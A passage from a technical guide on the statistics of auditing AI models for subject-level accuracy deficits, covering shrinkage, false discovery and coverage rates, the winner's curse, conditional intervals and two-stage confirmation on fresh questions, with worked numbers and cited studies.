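Statisticians call this shrinkage or partial pooling. The estimate moves further when the measurement is noisy (large σ) or when the subjects appear similar (small τ).

*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) argues that shrinkage often makes a separate correction unnecessary. Classical corrections leave each estimate unchanged and require stronger evidence to call it significant. A hierarchical model shrinks the estimates toward each other, which removes most of the differences produced by noise. It shrinks them more when the data show little real variation.

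They tested this with simulations based on a study of coaching for the SAT, a college admissions test, in eight schools. The true effects varied between schools with a standard deviation of 5 points, less than the standard errors of 9 to 18 points. Without correction, 7% of comparisons between pairs of schools were significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With the hierarchical model, 0.5% of comparisons were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. The model found at least one significant difference in 5% of simulations, compared with 47% for the uncorrected tests. It acts as a correction here and, like other corrections, finds fewer differences.

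Gelman and colleagues also object to the null hypothesis that an effect is exactly zero. They argue that this is almost never true in education and social policy, so researchers should worry about getting an effect's direction or size wrong. They accept that the hypothesis can make sense in genetics, where a treatment may have no effect on most genes.

A subject scan can resemble either case. Two separately trained versions of a model will differ at least slightly on nearly every subject, as schools do. But if a provider adds a filter for a few subjects to an otherwise unchanged model, the true deficit elsewhere may be exactly zero. The auditor has to choose a shape for the common distribution that fits the case they are looking for.

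### HiBayES and AI evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has applied this approach to evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that groups benchmarks into domains such as coding and reasoning. The model treats the number of correct answers as binomial and places normal distributions on the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), at each level. It estimates all parameters together, and the paper claims that this removes the need to adjust for multiple comparisons.

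In one example, Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. The hierarchical model found differences on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Ordinary t-tests found the same two differences. This example barely tests the claim about multiple comparisons, because four benchmarks give few chances for a false alarm and 257 to 3,498 questions on each leave little noise to shrink.

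For a subject scan, an auditor would also have to change this statistical model so that its normal distribution describes deficits relative to the baseline instead of accuracies. The current version pulls an AI model's score on one coding benchmark toward that model's average on coding, so a hard subject would look easier than it is.

The paper's rule for declaring two models equivalent, which requires only that one 95% interval lie entirely inside the other, is riskier. Suppose the baseline scores 72.4% on 2,000 questions and the audited model scores 62.4% on 50. Before any shrinkage, the intervals are roughly 70% to 74% and 49% to 76%. The rule would declare the models equivalent despite a measured deficit of 10 points, even though 50 questions are too few to tell whether they are.

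*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* provides stronger evidence for a different benefit, stable estimates. Its hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling whole clusters. This result doesn't show how many false accusations the models would produce in a scan.

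### Two models of the same 12-point deficit

The running example allows a more direct test of the argument for shrinkage. The true deficits are 10 points in ten subjects and zero in the other 290, so their mean is 0.33 points and their variance is 3.2. If the auditor fits a single normal distribution with this mean and variance, the shrinkage factor is 3.2/(3.2 + 10), or 0.24. A subject with a measured deficit of 12 points gets an estimate of

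0.33 + 0.24 × (12 − 0.33) ≈ 3.2 points.

The alternative is the two-group model behind the local false discovery rate, in which a subject has lost either nothing or 10 points. Under this model, the same subject has a 97% chance of being degraded.

| Measured deficit | Estimate with one normal distribution | Chance of degradation with two groups | Estimate with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 1.7 points | 9% | 0.9 points |
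| 9 points | 2.4 points | 65% | 6.5 points |
| 12 points | 3.2 points | 97% | 9.7 points |
| 15 points | 3.9 points | 99.9% | 10.0 points |

The normal model shrinks every deficit by the same factor. The two-group model shrinks a 6-point deficit, which is probably noise, almost to zero, but shrinks a 15-point deficit only to 10 points, the model's value for degraded subjects.

The normal model still chooses subjects well. If the auditor flags every subject with at least a 95% chance of a deficit above zero under the model, the threshold is a measured deficit of 9.5 points. This rule produces an average of 5.6 true flags and 0.4 false alarms, close to the results of BH at 5%. So far, Gelman and colleagues' argument holds, because shrinkage has limited false alarms as a correction would. But the model is badly wrong about the size of the deficits. After a measurement of 12 points, it assigns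 almost no probability to a true deficit of 10 points.

Luettgau and colleagues ran into a similar problem with GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks. Models tended to pass a task on every attempt or on none, so a distribution with a single peak fitted badly. They switched to a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate and can put most tasks near 0% or 100%. An auditor who expects rare, large deficits needs to make a comparable change to the assumed distribution of deficits across subjects.

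### What the models assume

The normal model assumes that deficits vary smoothly around an average and that extreme ones are very rare, which is reasonable for the side effects of retraining. Shrinking toward field averages adds the assumption that subjects in a field are alike. Suppose a field's average deficit is 3 points and the true deficits of its subjects have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. A subject in that field with a measured deficit of zero gets an estimated deficit of 2.3 points, mostly because of the other subjects in the field. That may be a good estimate, but it would be poor grounds for an accusation about that subject.

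The two-group model assumes that most subjects are exactly intact, and its result also depends on how many are degraded and by how much. If only one of the 300 subjects were degraded, the chance that a measured 12-point deficit was real would fall from 97% to 79%. If ten were degraded but each had lost only 5 points, the chance would be 80%.

The scan offers some evidence about which model fits. In the running example, the normal model predicts 0.2 subjects with measured deficits above 12 points, and the two-group model predicts 2.7. Finding two or three such subjects would therefore be a good reason to reject the normal model, provided the auditor has first ruled out a faulty baseline or grader.

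## Estimating the size of a deficit after picking the worst subjects

The measured deficit in a flagged subject usually overstates how much accuracy the model has lost there. A subject gets flagged partly because its true deficit is large and partly because the model was unlucky with the questions the auditor drew, and the measurement includes both effects. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

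### The size of the exaggeration

In the running example, Bonferroni flags only measured deficits of 11.3 points or more, so every degraded subject on its list looks worse than its true 10 points. If δ is the true deficit, σ the standard error and c the cut-off, the average measured deficit of a subject that passes is

δ + σ × φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)), with a = (c − δ)/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density. For δ = 10 and c = 11.3, the second term is 3.4, so the flagged subjects average 13.4 points.

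| True deficit | Average measured deficit if it passes Bonferroni (11.3 points) | Average measured deficit if it passes BH (8.95 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 12.1 points | 9.9 points |
| 5 points | 12.5 points | 10.5 points |
| 10 points | 13.4 points | 11.9 points |
| 15 points | 15.7 points | 15.2 points |
| 20 points | 20.0 points | 20.0 points |

Selection hardly affects the measured deficit of subjects whose true deficit is far past the cut-off. For subjects whose true deficit is below the cut-off, the measured deficit is almost useless as a guide to the true size. Among subjects that pass Bonferroni, the measured deficits of an intact subject and one that has truly lost 10 points differ by little more than a point on average.

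Ranking has the same effect as a cut-off. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect on public leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*. One leaderboard ranks 173 AI models on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Its two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which the researchers estimate is 0.9 points too high. To check their correction, they ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. The uncorrected error would be smaller with the full set of tasks, since half the tasks give noisier scores. At the bottom of the table, which is the part that interests an auditor, estimates are biased downward, as Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inference for Losers*.

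The bias is larger in the running example, where the worst of the 300 subjects typically shows a deficit of about 15 points when its true deficit is 10.

### Ordinary intervals on flagged subjects

The usual 95% confidence interval is the measured deficit plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 6.2 points here. It contains the true deficit 95% of the time for a subject the auditor chose in advance. But if a subject with a true deficit of 5 points passes the Bonferroni threshold, its measured deficit is at least 11.3 points, so the interval starts at 5.1 or higher and never contains the true deficit.

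On a BH list, the intervals for false alarms always miss the true deficit of zero, because a measured deficit of 8.95 points or more puts the lower end above zero. The intervals for subjects with a 10-point deficit miss only 4% of the time. Of the seven or so intervals on a typical list, about 0.9 miss on average, or 13% instead of the nominal 5%. On the uncorrected list, which has 14.5 false alarms, 31% of the intervals miss.

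### The false coverage rate

The false coverage rate, or FCR, is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value, counted as zero when the auditor reports none:

FCR = E[number of intervals that miss / max(R, 1)],

where R is the number of selected subjects. Benjamini and Yekutieli introduced a way to limit it in 2005. The auditor

1. runs BH at level q on all m subjects and counts the flags, R;
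2. computes R × q/m;
3. gives each flagged subject an interval at the confidence level 1 − R × q/m.

With 7 of 300 subjects flagged at q = 10%, R × q/m is 0.0023, so each interval must be at about the 99.8% confidence level. Each interval then extends 3.04 standard errors, or 9.6 points, on either side of the estimate, compared with 5.2 points for an ordinary 90% interval.

For independent subjects, the proof is the same as for BH, except that it counts intervals that miss the true value instead of false alarms. Each of the m subjects adds at most q/m to the FCR, so the FCR is at most q.

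An auditor could instead ask for a 90% chance that all 300 possible intervals are right at once. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) notes that such simultaneous coverage guarantees coverage on average over the selected intervals, but that the reverse is not true. Here, the stronger guarantee requires intervals of plus or minus 11.3 points.

The lower end of the interval matters most for an accusation. Using the same error probability on one side only, the auditor can report that a flagged subject's deficit is at least its measured value minus 8.95 points, or at least 3 points for a subject measured at 12. This bound is never below zero for a subject that BH has flagged, so it cannot contradict the flag. The two-sided interval can include zero even for a flagged subject, and runs from −0.7 to 18.6 points for one that only just makes the list.

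Like the FDR, the FCR is an average over the list. In the running example it is about 5%, half the permitted 10%, but nearly all the intervals that miss the true value belong to false alarms. The true deficit for a false alarm is zero, and about half of the false alarms' intervals exclude it. The adjustment also doesn't move the center of the interval, so the estimate for a subject with a measured deficit of 13.4 points is still 13.4.

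### Conditioning on having passed the cut-off

Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, control the error rate separately for each selected question. Their principle is that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their first example, scientists test only effects whose estimates are more than one standard error from zero. The ordinary 5% test then wrongly rejects 16% of the true null hypotheses they test. Raising the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.41 standard errors brings the rate back to 5%.

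An auditor can compare a flagged subject's measured deficit with the deficits expected among intact subjects that pass the cut-off by chance. In a Bonferroni scan with a cut-off of 11.3 points, an intact subject reaches the cut-off about 0.017% of the time and 12 points about 0.007% of the time. Among intact subjects that pass, 44% therefore show a deficit of 12 points or more, so a measurement of 12 points adds no evidence of degradation beyond the fact that the subject passed. Fewer than one in a million intact subjects that pass would show a deficit of 20 points or more.

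To turn this into an interval, the auditor uses the truncated normal distribution, which is the normal distribution with everything below the cut-off removed and the rest scaled up to a total of 1. For a measured deficit d and a possible true deficit δ, the probability of a result at least as large as d, given that the subject passed, is

G(δ) = [1 − Φ((d − δ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((c − δ)/σ)].

The 95% interval contains every δ for which G is between 2.5% and 97.5%. The δ at which G equals 50% is a median-unbiased estimate, meaning it is as likely to be too high as too low.

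| Measured deficit | Ordinary 95% interval | Conditional 95% interval | Median-unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 5.8 to 18.2 | −45 to 16.7 | 2.0 |
| 14 points | 7.8 to 20.2 | −0.5 to 20.0 | 12.6 |
| 16 points | 9.8 to 22.2 | 6.9 to 22.2 | 15.7 |
| 20 points | 13.8 to 26.2 | 13.4 to 26.2 | 20.0 |

The correction hardly matters for an observed deficit of 20 points, but at 12 points the interval has in effect no lower limit. Its lower end of −45 would mean that the model beat the baseline by 45 points, which is impossible when the baseline is 72.4%. The interval is this wide because a subject whose true deficit is far below the cut-off can pass only by a small margin, whatever that true deficit is. Subjects that pass have an average observed deficit of 12.1 points if their true deficit is zero and 11.8 if it is −10, so we cannot tell the two apart from a result of 12.

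Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, proved that the expected length of such an interval is infinite whenever the truncation leaves a range that is bounded on one side, as a cut-off does. When an estimate is a small distance x from the cut-off, the interval's length grows like 1/x, and the chance of an estimate landing within x of the cut-off is proportional to x. Very long intervals are therefore common enough to make the average length infinite. Most intervals are still finite and many are short, but the length exceeded by 0.1% of intervals is roughly ten times the length exceeded by 1%. According to *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals* (2020), several later extensions of the method avoid infinite expected length.

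In the running example, 71% of the degraded subjects that pass Bonferroni would get a conditional interval that includes zero. Their flags remain valid, because passing a cut-off of one in 6,000 is strong evidence of degradation, and the conditional method excludes that evidence by design when estimating the size of the deficit.

The result also depends on the auditor's cut-off. If BH flagged the same subject at 12 points along with six others, the cut-off would be 8.95 points. With the other subjects' results held fixed, the estimate would be 10.9 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 18.1. The stricter rule makes the flag more trustworthy but the estimate of size much worse.

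Both calculations rely on the far tail of the normal distribution. Fithian and colleagues warn that an approximation good enough for an ordinary test may be poor after conditioning on a high threshold. For the subject with a 30-to-10 split, the exact p-value was already about 40% higher than the approximate one, and ratios of tail probabilities can be even less accurate.

Conditioning does have an advantage when many auditors work separately. Fithian and colleagues show that if each group controls its own error rate given selection, the error rate across the whole field is also controlled in the long run, without coordination. They note that no such result holds for the FWER or the FDR.

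### Naming only the worst subject

An auditor may report only the subject with the largest measured deficit. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, worked out the conditional interval for this case, with the best treatment in a trial as their example. The second-worst subject's result replaces the cut-off. If the worst subject's deficit is much larger than the others, the interval is close to the ordinary one. But in the running example, the worst subject's deficit is typically only 1.7 points larger than the second worst's, so the interval will often be very wide.

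The hybrid method limits how far the conditional interval can extend. The auditor first computes a simultaneous interval at a very high confidence level, then computes the conditional interval assuming that the first one contains the true value. The final interval can never extend beyond the first. Because there is a small chance that the assumption is false, the auditor uses a slightly higher confidence level for the conditional interval. With 300 subjects, a 99.5% simultaneous interval is plus or minus 13.6 points. If the worst subject has a measured deficit of 12 points, the hybrid interval cannot go below −1.6.

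However, the hybrid interval has a weaker guarantee than the conditional one. It is right 95% of the time on average over the subjects the auditor might have named, while the conditional interval is right that often for each of those subjects. A provider accused of underperformance in chemistry could reasonably ask for the conditional interval.

The correction can be large. In data from an experiment on matching charitable donations, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey found that their corrected estimates for the best treatment fell below the lower end of the ordinary confidence interval. They also tested the normal shrinkage model from the previous section in simulations based on economic mobility in American neighborhoods. Shrinkage reduced the winner's curse but didn't eliminate it, because it is guaranteed to remove the bias only when the true effects follow the assumed distribution.

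Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, proposed another method, the zoom correction, which allows any dependence between subjects and doesn't require normal errors. It starts from simultaneous intervals and reduces the allowance for subjects too far behind to have plausibly come first. For the lower end of the interval, this happens only when a subject trails the worst one by more than four times the interval's half-width. In the running example that is at least 25 points, so the method would help very little.

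### Redrawing subjects after seeing the scores

All of these corrections assume that the auditor chose from a fixed list by a known rule. Often the list itself changes after the scores come in. Suppose organic chemistry has 200 questions, of which only the baseline answers 25 correctly and only the audited model answers 15 correctly. The deficit is 5 points, too small to flag. The auditor reads through the failures, notices that many concern stereochemistry, and makes it a subject of its own:

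| | Questions | Only baseline right | Only audited model right | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereochemistry | 60 | 14 | 1 | 21.7 points |
| Other organic chemistry | 140 | 11 | 14 | −2.1 points |
| Total | 200 | 25 | 15 | 5 points |

McNemar's exact test gives stereochemistry a p-value of 0.0005. In a scan of 300 subjects, BH at 10% would flag it if at least one other subject had a p-value of 0.00067 or less. The report would list 301 subjects, but that count omits reaction mechanisms and spectroscopy, which the auditor would also have separated out if the failures had clustered there. Each was another chance of a false alarm.

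Merging the worst subjects into one is just as risky. In a scan where nobody has degraded anything, the three worst of 300 subjects typically show deficits of about 9.1, 8.1 and 7.5 points. Pooled into one subject with 600 questions, they have an average deficit of 8.2 points and a standard error of 1.8. The p-value is about one in 300,000, which is one-fiftieth of the Bonferroni cut-off for 300 subjects. But there are almost 4.5 million ways to choose three subjects out of 300, so a p-value this small is unsurprising. An honest auditor would merge only subjects that belong together, which rules out most of those combinations. Nobody can say exactly how many remain, because that depends on which groupings would have seemed natural if the results had been different.

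Conditional inference can't correct the estimated deficit when an auditor has redrawn a subject after reading the failures. Fithian and colleagues' method lets a researcher pick a subgroup of patients after seeing the data, but only if the researcher can describe which data would have led to that choice. The auditor has no such rule to condition on.

The auditor can list the possible subjects before scoring anything, and *EvalTree* (2025) describes a way to build them automatically. A language model writes down the capability each question requires, and an algorithm then repeatedly divides the benchmark into smaller groups of questions that require similar capabilities. The grouping does not depend on the audited model's answers, so it does not favor any result, but the auditor still has to correct for every group that could end up in the report. If each group splits into at least two parts,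 the 60,000 questions in the running example could yield up to 59,999 groups. A Bonferroni correction for all of them would raise the deficit required on 200 questions from 11.3 points to 15.1.

Choosing among prompts is another hidden form of selection. An auditor who tries five wordings on each of 300 subjects and keeps whichever shows the largest deficit has run up to 1,500 tests. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite case, in which people tune a prompt on benchmark questions and report its best score. In the paper's experiments with eleven open models, this practice could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped at all. The paper recommends freezing the shortlist of prompts and evaluating it on separate questions. Using new questions also solves the auditor's problem, even when nobody can reconstruct how the auditor chose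 a subject.

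## Confirming flagged subjects on fresh questions

An auditor can treat the flags from a scan as a list of subjects to test again. In a two-stage design, the auditor screens every subject with a lenient test, then applies a strict test to the flagged subjects using questions that were not in the screen. The questions in the first stage are the screening sample, and those in the second are the confirmation sample.

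Retesting on fresh questions works because luck does not carry over to them. In the running example, the intact subjects that fail a 5% screen score an average of 6.5 points below the baseline on the screening sample, but their expected deficit on fresh questions is zero. A degraded subject should again score about 10 points below the baseline.

### Why the second correction counts only the flagged subjects

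Suppose the auditor carries 24 of the 300 subjects forward and applies a Bonferroni correction to the second round of tests. The cut-off is then 0.05/24 instead of 0.05/300, which looks like hiding the other 276 tests.

Guo and Romano (2017), in *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing*, set out the condition that makes it legitimate. Take the results of the screen as given, and let s be the number of subjects carried forward. If the second test of an intact subject is independent of the screening results, knowing that the subject was flagged doesn't change the distribution of its new p-value. The chance that this p-value is at or below α/s is still at most α/s. At most s intact subjects are on the list, so

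P(any false alarm, given the screen) ≤ s × α/s = α.

This holds for every possible outcome of the screen, so the overall FWER is also at most α.

The second-stage results don't need to be independent of each other, because the proof again uses Boole's inequality. But the second test of each intact subject must be independent of the screening results for all subjects, including its own. Reusing the baseline model's answers from the screen breaks this condition, because lucky baseline answers can make an intact subject look worse in both tests.

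The proof also doesn't depend on how the auditor chose the list. They can carry forward the 24 worst subjects, add one because of a rumor, or split stereochemistry off from organic chemistry after reading the failures. Each subject on the list adds one test to the second stage, however many alternatives the auditor considered.

Guo and Romano note that for the second test, the auditor can replace Bonferroni with Holm's procedure on the selected subjects, or with BH to limit the FDR.

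### The running example in two stages

The screen applies the uncorrected 5% test to 200 questions per subject. On average, it flags about 24 subjects, of which 14.5 are intact and 9.4 are degraded. The auditor then asks 1,000 fresh questions on each flagged subject.

With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls from 3.16 to 1.41 points. A Bonferroni correction over 24 subjects requires a z-value of 2.87, or a measured deficit of 4.1 points. The test misses a subject with a true deficit of 10 points fewer than 1 time in 50,000, so the auditor confirms practically all of the 9.4 degraded subjects that reach it. The 14.5 intact subjects produce 0.03 false alarms on average.

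The total is 60,000 + 24,000 = 84,000 questions. If the baseline comes from another model, that model has to answer them too. With the same total, a single-stage audit could ask 280 questions per subject.

| Design | 10-point deficits found, out of 10 | 5-point deficits found, out of 10 | False alarms in the 10-point case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, Bonferroni at 5% | 9.4 | 3.7 | 0.03 |
| One stage, Bonferroni at 5% | 5.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
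| One stage, BH at 10% | 8.4 | about 1 | 0.9 |

The two-stage design detects more degraded subjects than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, while still controlling the probability of any false positive, which is a stricter guarantee than Benjamini-Hochberg provides. A single-stage test with a Bonferroni correction would need 156,000 questions to detect 10-point deficits as reliably.

For 5-point deficits, most of the losses occur in the screen, which flags only 4.7 of the ten degraded subjects. The confirmation then loses one more. The auditor could recover most of that second loss by using BH at 10% in the confirmation stage, which would confirm 4.5 subjects but raise the expected number of false alarms to about 0.4.

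The confirmation sample also gives a much better estimate of each deficit's size. The ordinary 95% interval is plus or minus 2.8 points, compared with 6.2 points after the screen. It needs no correction for the winner's curse from the screen because it excludes the screening answers. Reporting only the confirmed subjects brings back a little of the bias when deficits are small. A true 5-point deficit that passes the second test measures about 5.5 points on average. The auditor can avoid this by reporting the new estimates for all 24 subjects, whether or not they pass.

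If the auditor only wanted to detect 10-point deficits, 500 fresh questions per subject would be nearly enough. That design requires 72,000 questions and confirms 9.2 degraded subjects, but its intervals are plus or minus 3.9 points.

### Splitting a fixed set of questions

The gain comes from asking more questions about the flagged subjects. Suppose an auditor has only the original 200 questions per subject and uses 100 for the screen and 100 for the confirmation. The screen then catches 7.2 of the ten degraded subjects, and the confirmation keeps 2.0 of those, fewer than the 3.4 that ordinary Bonferroni finds with all 200 questions.

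Guo and Romano reached a similar result for large numbers of tests. At best, a split sample can reliably detect effects as small as Bonferroni can on the full sample. The smaller correction in the second stage only makes up for the data used in the first.

Another proposed two-stage method uses all the data in both stages. It selects hypotheses by the sum of the squared observations and then tests the selected ones with an ordinary t-test. For normal data with a known variance, the sum of squares and the t-statistic are independent when the true mean is zero, so the selection does not bias the test.

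In a subject scan, the counterpart is to filter subjects by the number of disagreements between the two models. Each question's score D is 1, −1 or 0, so this number equals the sum of the squared scores. If a subject is intact, the number carries no information about which model wins the disagreements. The auditor can therefore drop every subject with, say, ten or fewer disagreements and run McNemar's exact test on the rest, correcting only for the subjects tested. The dropped subjects could not have passed the Bonferroni cut-off anyway. If there are 100 of them, dropping them loosens the cut-off slightly, from one in 6,000 to one in 4,000, without requiring extra questions.

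### How lenient to make the screen

A degraded subject that the screen fails to flag is not tested again, so the screen should be lenient. But every intact subject it flags uses up fresh questions. In the table below, screening still uses 60,000 questions, and the flagged subjects share 24,000 fresh ones equally.

| Screening level | Subjects carried forward | Fresh questions on each | 10-point deficits confirmed | 5-point deficits confirmed |
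|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 2,200 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 24 | 1,000 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 39 | 620 | 9.6 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 68 | 350 | 8.4 | 1.2 |

(The second and third columns are for 10-point deficits. With 5-point deficits the 5% screen carries forward only 19 subjects, so each gets about 1,250 questions and the auditor confirms 4.2 of them instead of 3.7.)

With this budget, the screen should be stricter when the deficits are small. Confirming a 5-point deficit takes many more questions than confirming a larger one, so the auditor can test only a few flagged subjects.

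How the auditor divides the budget between the stages has little effect on the number of confirmed subjects, provided the screening level is adjusted to match. For 10-point deficits and 84,000 questions in total, screening with 100 questions per subject at the 20% level leads to 9.2 confirmed subjects, compared with 9.5 for 150 questions at the 15% level and 9.6 for 200 at the 10% level. If the auditor kept the 5% level with only 100 screening questions, the screen alone would miss almost three of the ten.

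Researchers in other fields choose these numbers by formal optimization. Geneticists usually look for the significance levels and division of samples that minimize the total cost for a given error rate and power, according to *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010). For drug researchers who test large numbers of chemicals in several stages, *Optimal design for high-throughput screening via false discovery rate control* (Feng, Basu and colleagues, 2017) presents a procedure that sets the number of repeat measurements at each stage within a total budget, while limiting the FDR in the confirmatory stage. An auditor can't optimize this way without guessing how many subjects are degraded and by how much, so it makes sense to pick a design that does reasonably well for several guesses, which in the table is the 5% screen.

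With a fixed screening level, auditors can't know in advance how much confirmation testing they will need to do. They could instead carry forward exactly the 24 worst subjects, which fixes the amount of testing but requires all of it even if the provider is honest in every subject.

The auditor can instead screen with BH at a loose level, such as 50%. If nobody degraded any subject, the audit then ends after the screen half of the time, whereas the 5% screen would carry forward 15 subjects on average. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2005 that if the auditor runs BH at level q₁ in the screen and at q₂ on the fresh questions, the FDR is at most q₁ × q₂, given independent or positively dependent results in each stage. After a screen at 50%, running BH at 20% on the fresh questions therefore keeps the FDR at or below 10%.

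### Whether to keep the screening answers in the final test

The auditor has 1,200 answers on each flagged subject but uses only 1,000 of them in the final test. Geneticists looking for variants linked to disease also had to choose whether to include first-stage data in the final test. To save money, they would test many variants on some of their samples and follow up the most promising ones on the rest. The standard practice was to treat the second stage as a replication of the first. Skol and colleagues (2006), in *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis*, argued for analyzing the two stages together instead. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* explains that a joint analysis uses the strength of the first-stage evidence, while a replication uses only the fact that the variant passed a threshold.

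If the confirmation test includes the screening answers, the selection effect returns, so the auditor needs a larger correction that counts all the screened subjects, including those that weren't flagged. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* combined both samples for the genes that passed its first stage, but applied a Bonferroni correction for all 3,205 original genes.

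Whether this is worthwhile depends on the relative size of the two samples:

| Final test | 10-point deficits, 200 fresh questions | 5-point deficits, 1,000 fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions only, Bonferroni over flagged subjects | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Both samples, Bonferroni over 300 subjects | 8.0 | 3.5 |

With 200 fresh questions, the screen supplies half the data, so discarding it loses a lot of statistical power. With 1,000, the screen supplies only a sixth, and the larger correction needed to include it loses slightly more power than the extra answers add. Bonferroni over all 300 subjects is stricter than necessary, because a false alarm has to pass both the screen and the final test. A more exact cut-off would help a little, raising 3.5 to about 3.9.

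The fresh questions alone seem a better basis for accusing a provider than the joint test, unless fresh questions are very scarce. The joint test is valid only if the auditor fixed the list of subjects and the screening rule in advance and followed them exactly, which rules out redrawn subjects. It also brings the winner's curse back into the estimate. A provider can check a test on 1,000 new questions without trusting any of the auditor's earlier work.

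### JANUS and three audits of Claude Haiku 4.5

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, applied a holdout check of this kind to a language model and measured how well it worked. Their procedure, JANUS, looks for properties of questions that go with more errors, such as a long input. A property's lift is the model's error rate on questions that have the property minus its error rate on the rest. JANUS has no baseline model, so a large lift may only mean that those questions are harder, but the statistical problem is the same as in a subject scan.

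The auditor first divides the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set, and then

1. computes the lift of every property on the discovery set;
2. creates decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling their yes/no labels across the questions, which keeps the group sizes but breaks any link with the errors;
3. estimates, for each possible threshold, what share of the selected properties would be false;
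4. takes the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10%, and carries forward every property whose lift is at least that large in either direction;
5. recomputes the lift of those properties on the holdout set, and confirms a property if both groups have enough questions, the lift has the same sign as before, and it is at least 10 percentage points.

For L real properties and K decoys, the estimate in step 3 is

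(L/K) × (decoys at or above the threshold)/(real properties at or above it),

with the denominator set to 1 if no real property reaches the threshold. This resembles the reasoning behind BH, with decoys in place of p-values. Repantis and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee a limit on the FDR.

The first of three audits of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 used 160 questions that asked the model to find a code in a document full of linked tables. Some were deliberately made harder by requiring a chain of three lookups instead of one. The model got 102 questions right, with an error rate of 65% on the long chains and 7.5% on the others. JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties tested. Five of them involved long chains, so they amount to one finding. Long chains raised the error rate by 67 percentage points on the discovery set and 48 on the holdout set. The sixth property was a lower error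 rate when the relevant rows came late in the tables.

The other two audits used public benchmarks, where nobody knew which properties should be flagged. On 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model got 84 right, and none of seven properties passed the first stage. On 115 of the shorter questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark of long documents, it got 56 right, and none of 41 properties passed. BH at 10% selected the same properties as JANUS in all three audits, so the decoys offered no visible advantage over ordinary p-values.

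To measure how often false findings occur, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors across the questions within each set, so that any finding would be false, and repeated the whole procedure 50,000 times. The table shows the share of runs with at least one false finding.

| Audit | BH at 10%, before holdout | BH at 10%, after | JANUS, before holdout | JANUS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
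| Linked tables | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2 because it used only 100 decoys for 41 properties. Each decoy above the threshold counts as 0.41 false findings, so a single property can pass only if it beats every decoy. If the lifts were independent and had no ties, the largest of 41 meaningless lifts would beat all 100 decoys 29% of the time (41/141). With 1,000 decoys, the share of runs with a false selection fell to 9.8%, and the share with a false confirmation fell to 3.7%.

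The holdout check removed 63% to 76% of the false reports. This is useful but weak compared with the second test in the running example, which stops all but 0.2% of the intact subjects that reach it. The holdout sets had only 60 to 80 questions, and at that size chance alone often produces a lift of more than 10 points. The rule also sets a minimum lift rather than testing for significance.

The small samples reduce power even more. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property truly raised the error rate above its 40% baseline, and counted how often JANUS confirmed it.

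| Audit size | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Difference needed for about 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46 to 47 points |

So finding nothing on the two public benchmarks is very weak evidence against differences of the size that matters in a subject scan, as the paper itself notes.

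More questions would help only up to a point, because of the 10-point minimum. A property with a true lift of exactly 10 points passes the holdout check about half the time, however large the sample. For larger lifts, Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of holdout questions needed. If half the questions have the property, the error rate on the rest is 40% and the true lift is 15 points, an 80% chance of passing the holdout check alone takes about 276 questions. An auditor who used the same rule in the running example would confirm only about 4.7 of the ten degraded subjects, because their true deficit is exactly 10 points. The minimum should be well below the deficits the auditor wants to find.

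### What makes a confirmation sample valid

The questions in the second test have to be new. Suppose the auditor has only 800 fresh questions on each flagged subject and reaches 1,000 by reusing the 200 questions and answers from the screen. An intact subject then has an average deficit of 6.5 points on a fifth of the sample. Its chance of being wrongly confirmed rises from 0.2% to about 1.6%, and the chance of at least one false alarm in the audit rises from 3% to about 21%. Paraphrases of the old questions would cause the same problem, but milder.

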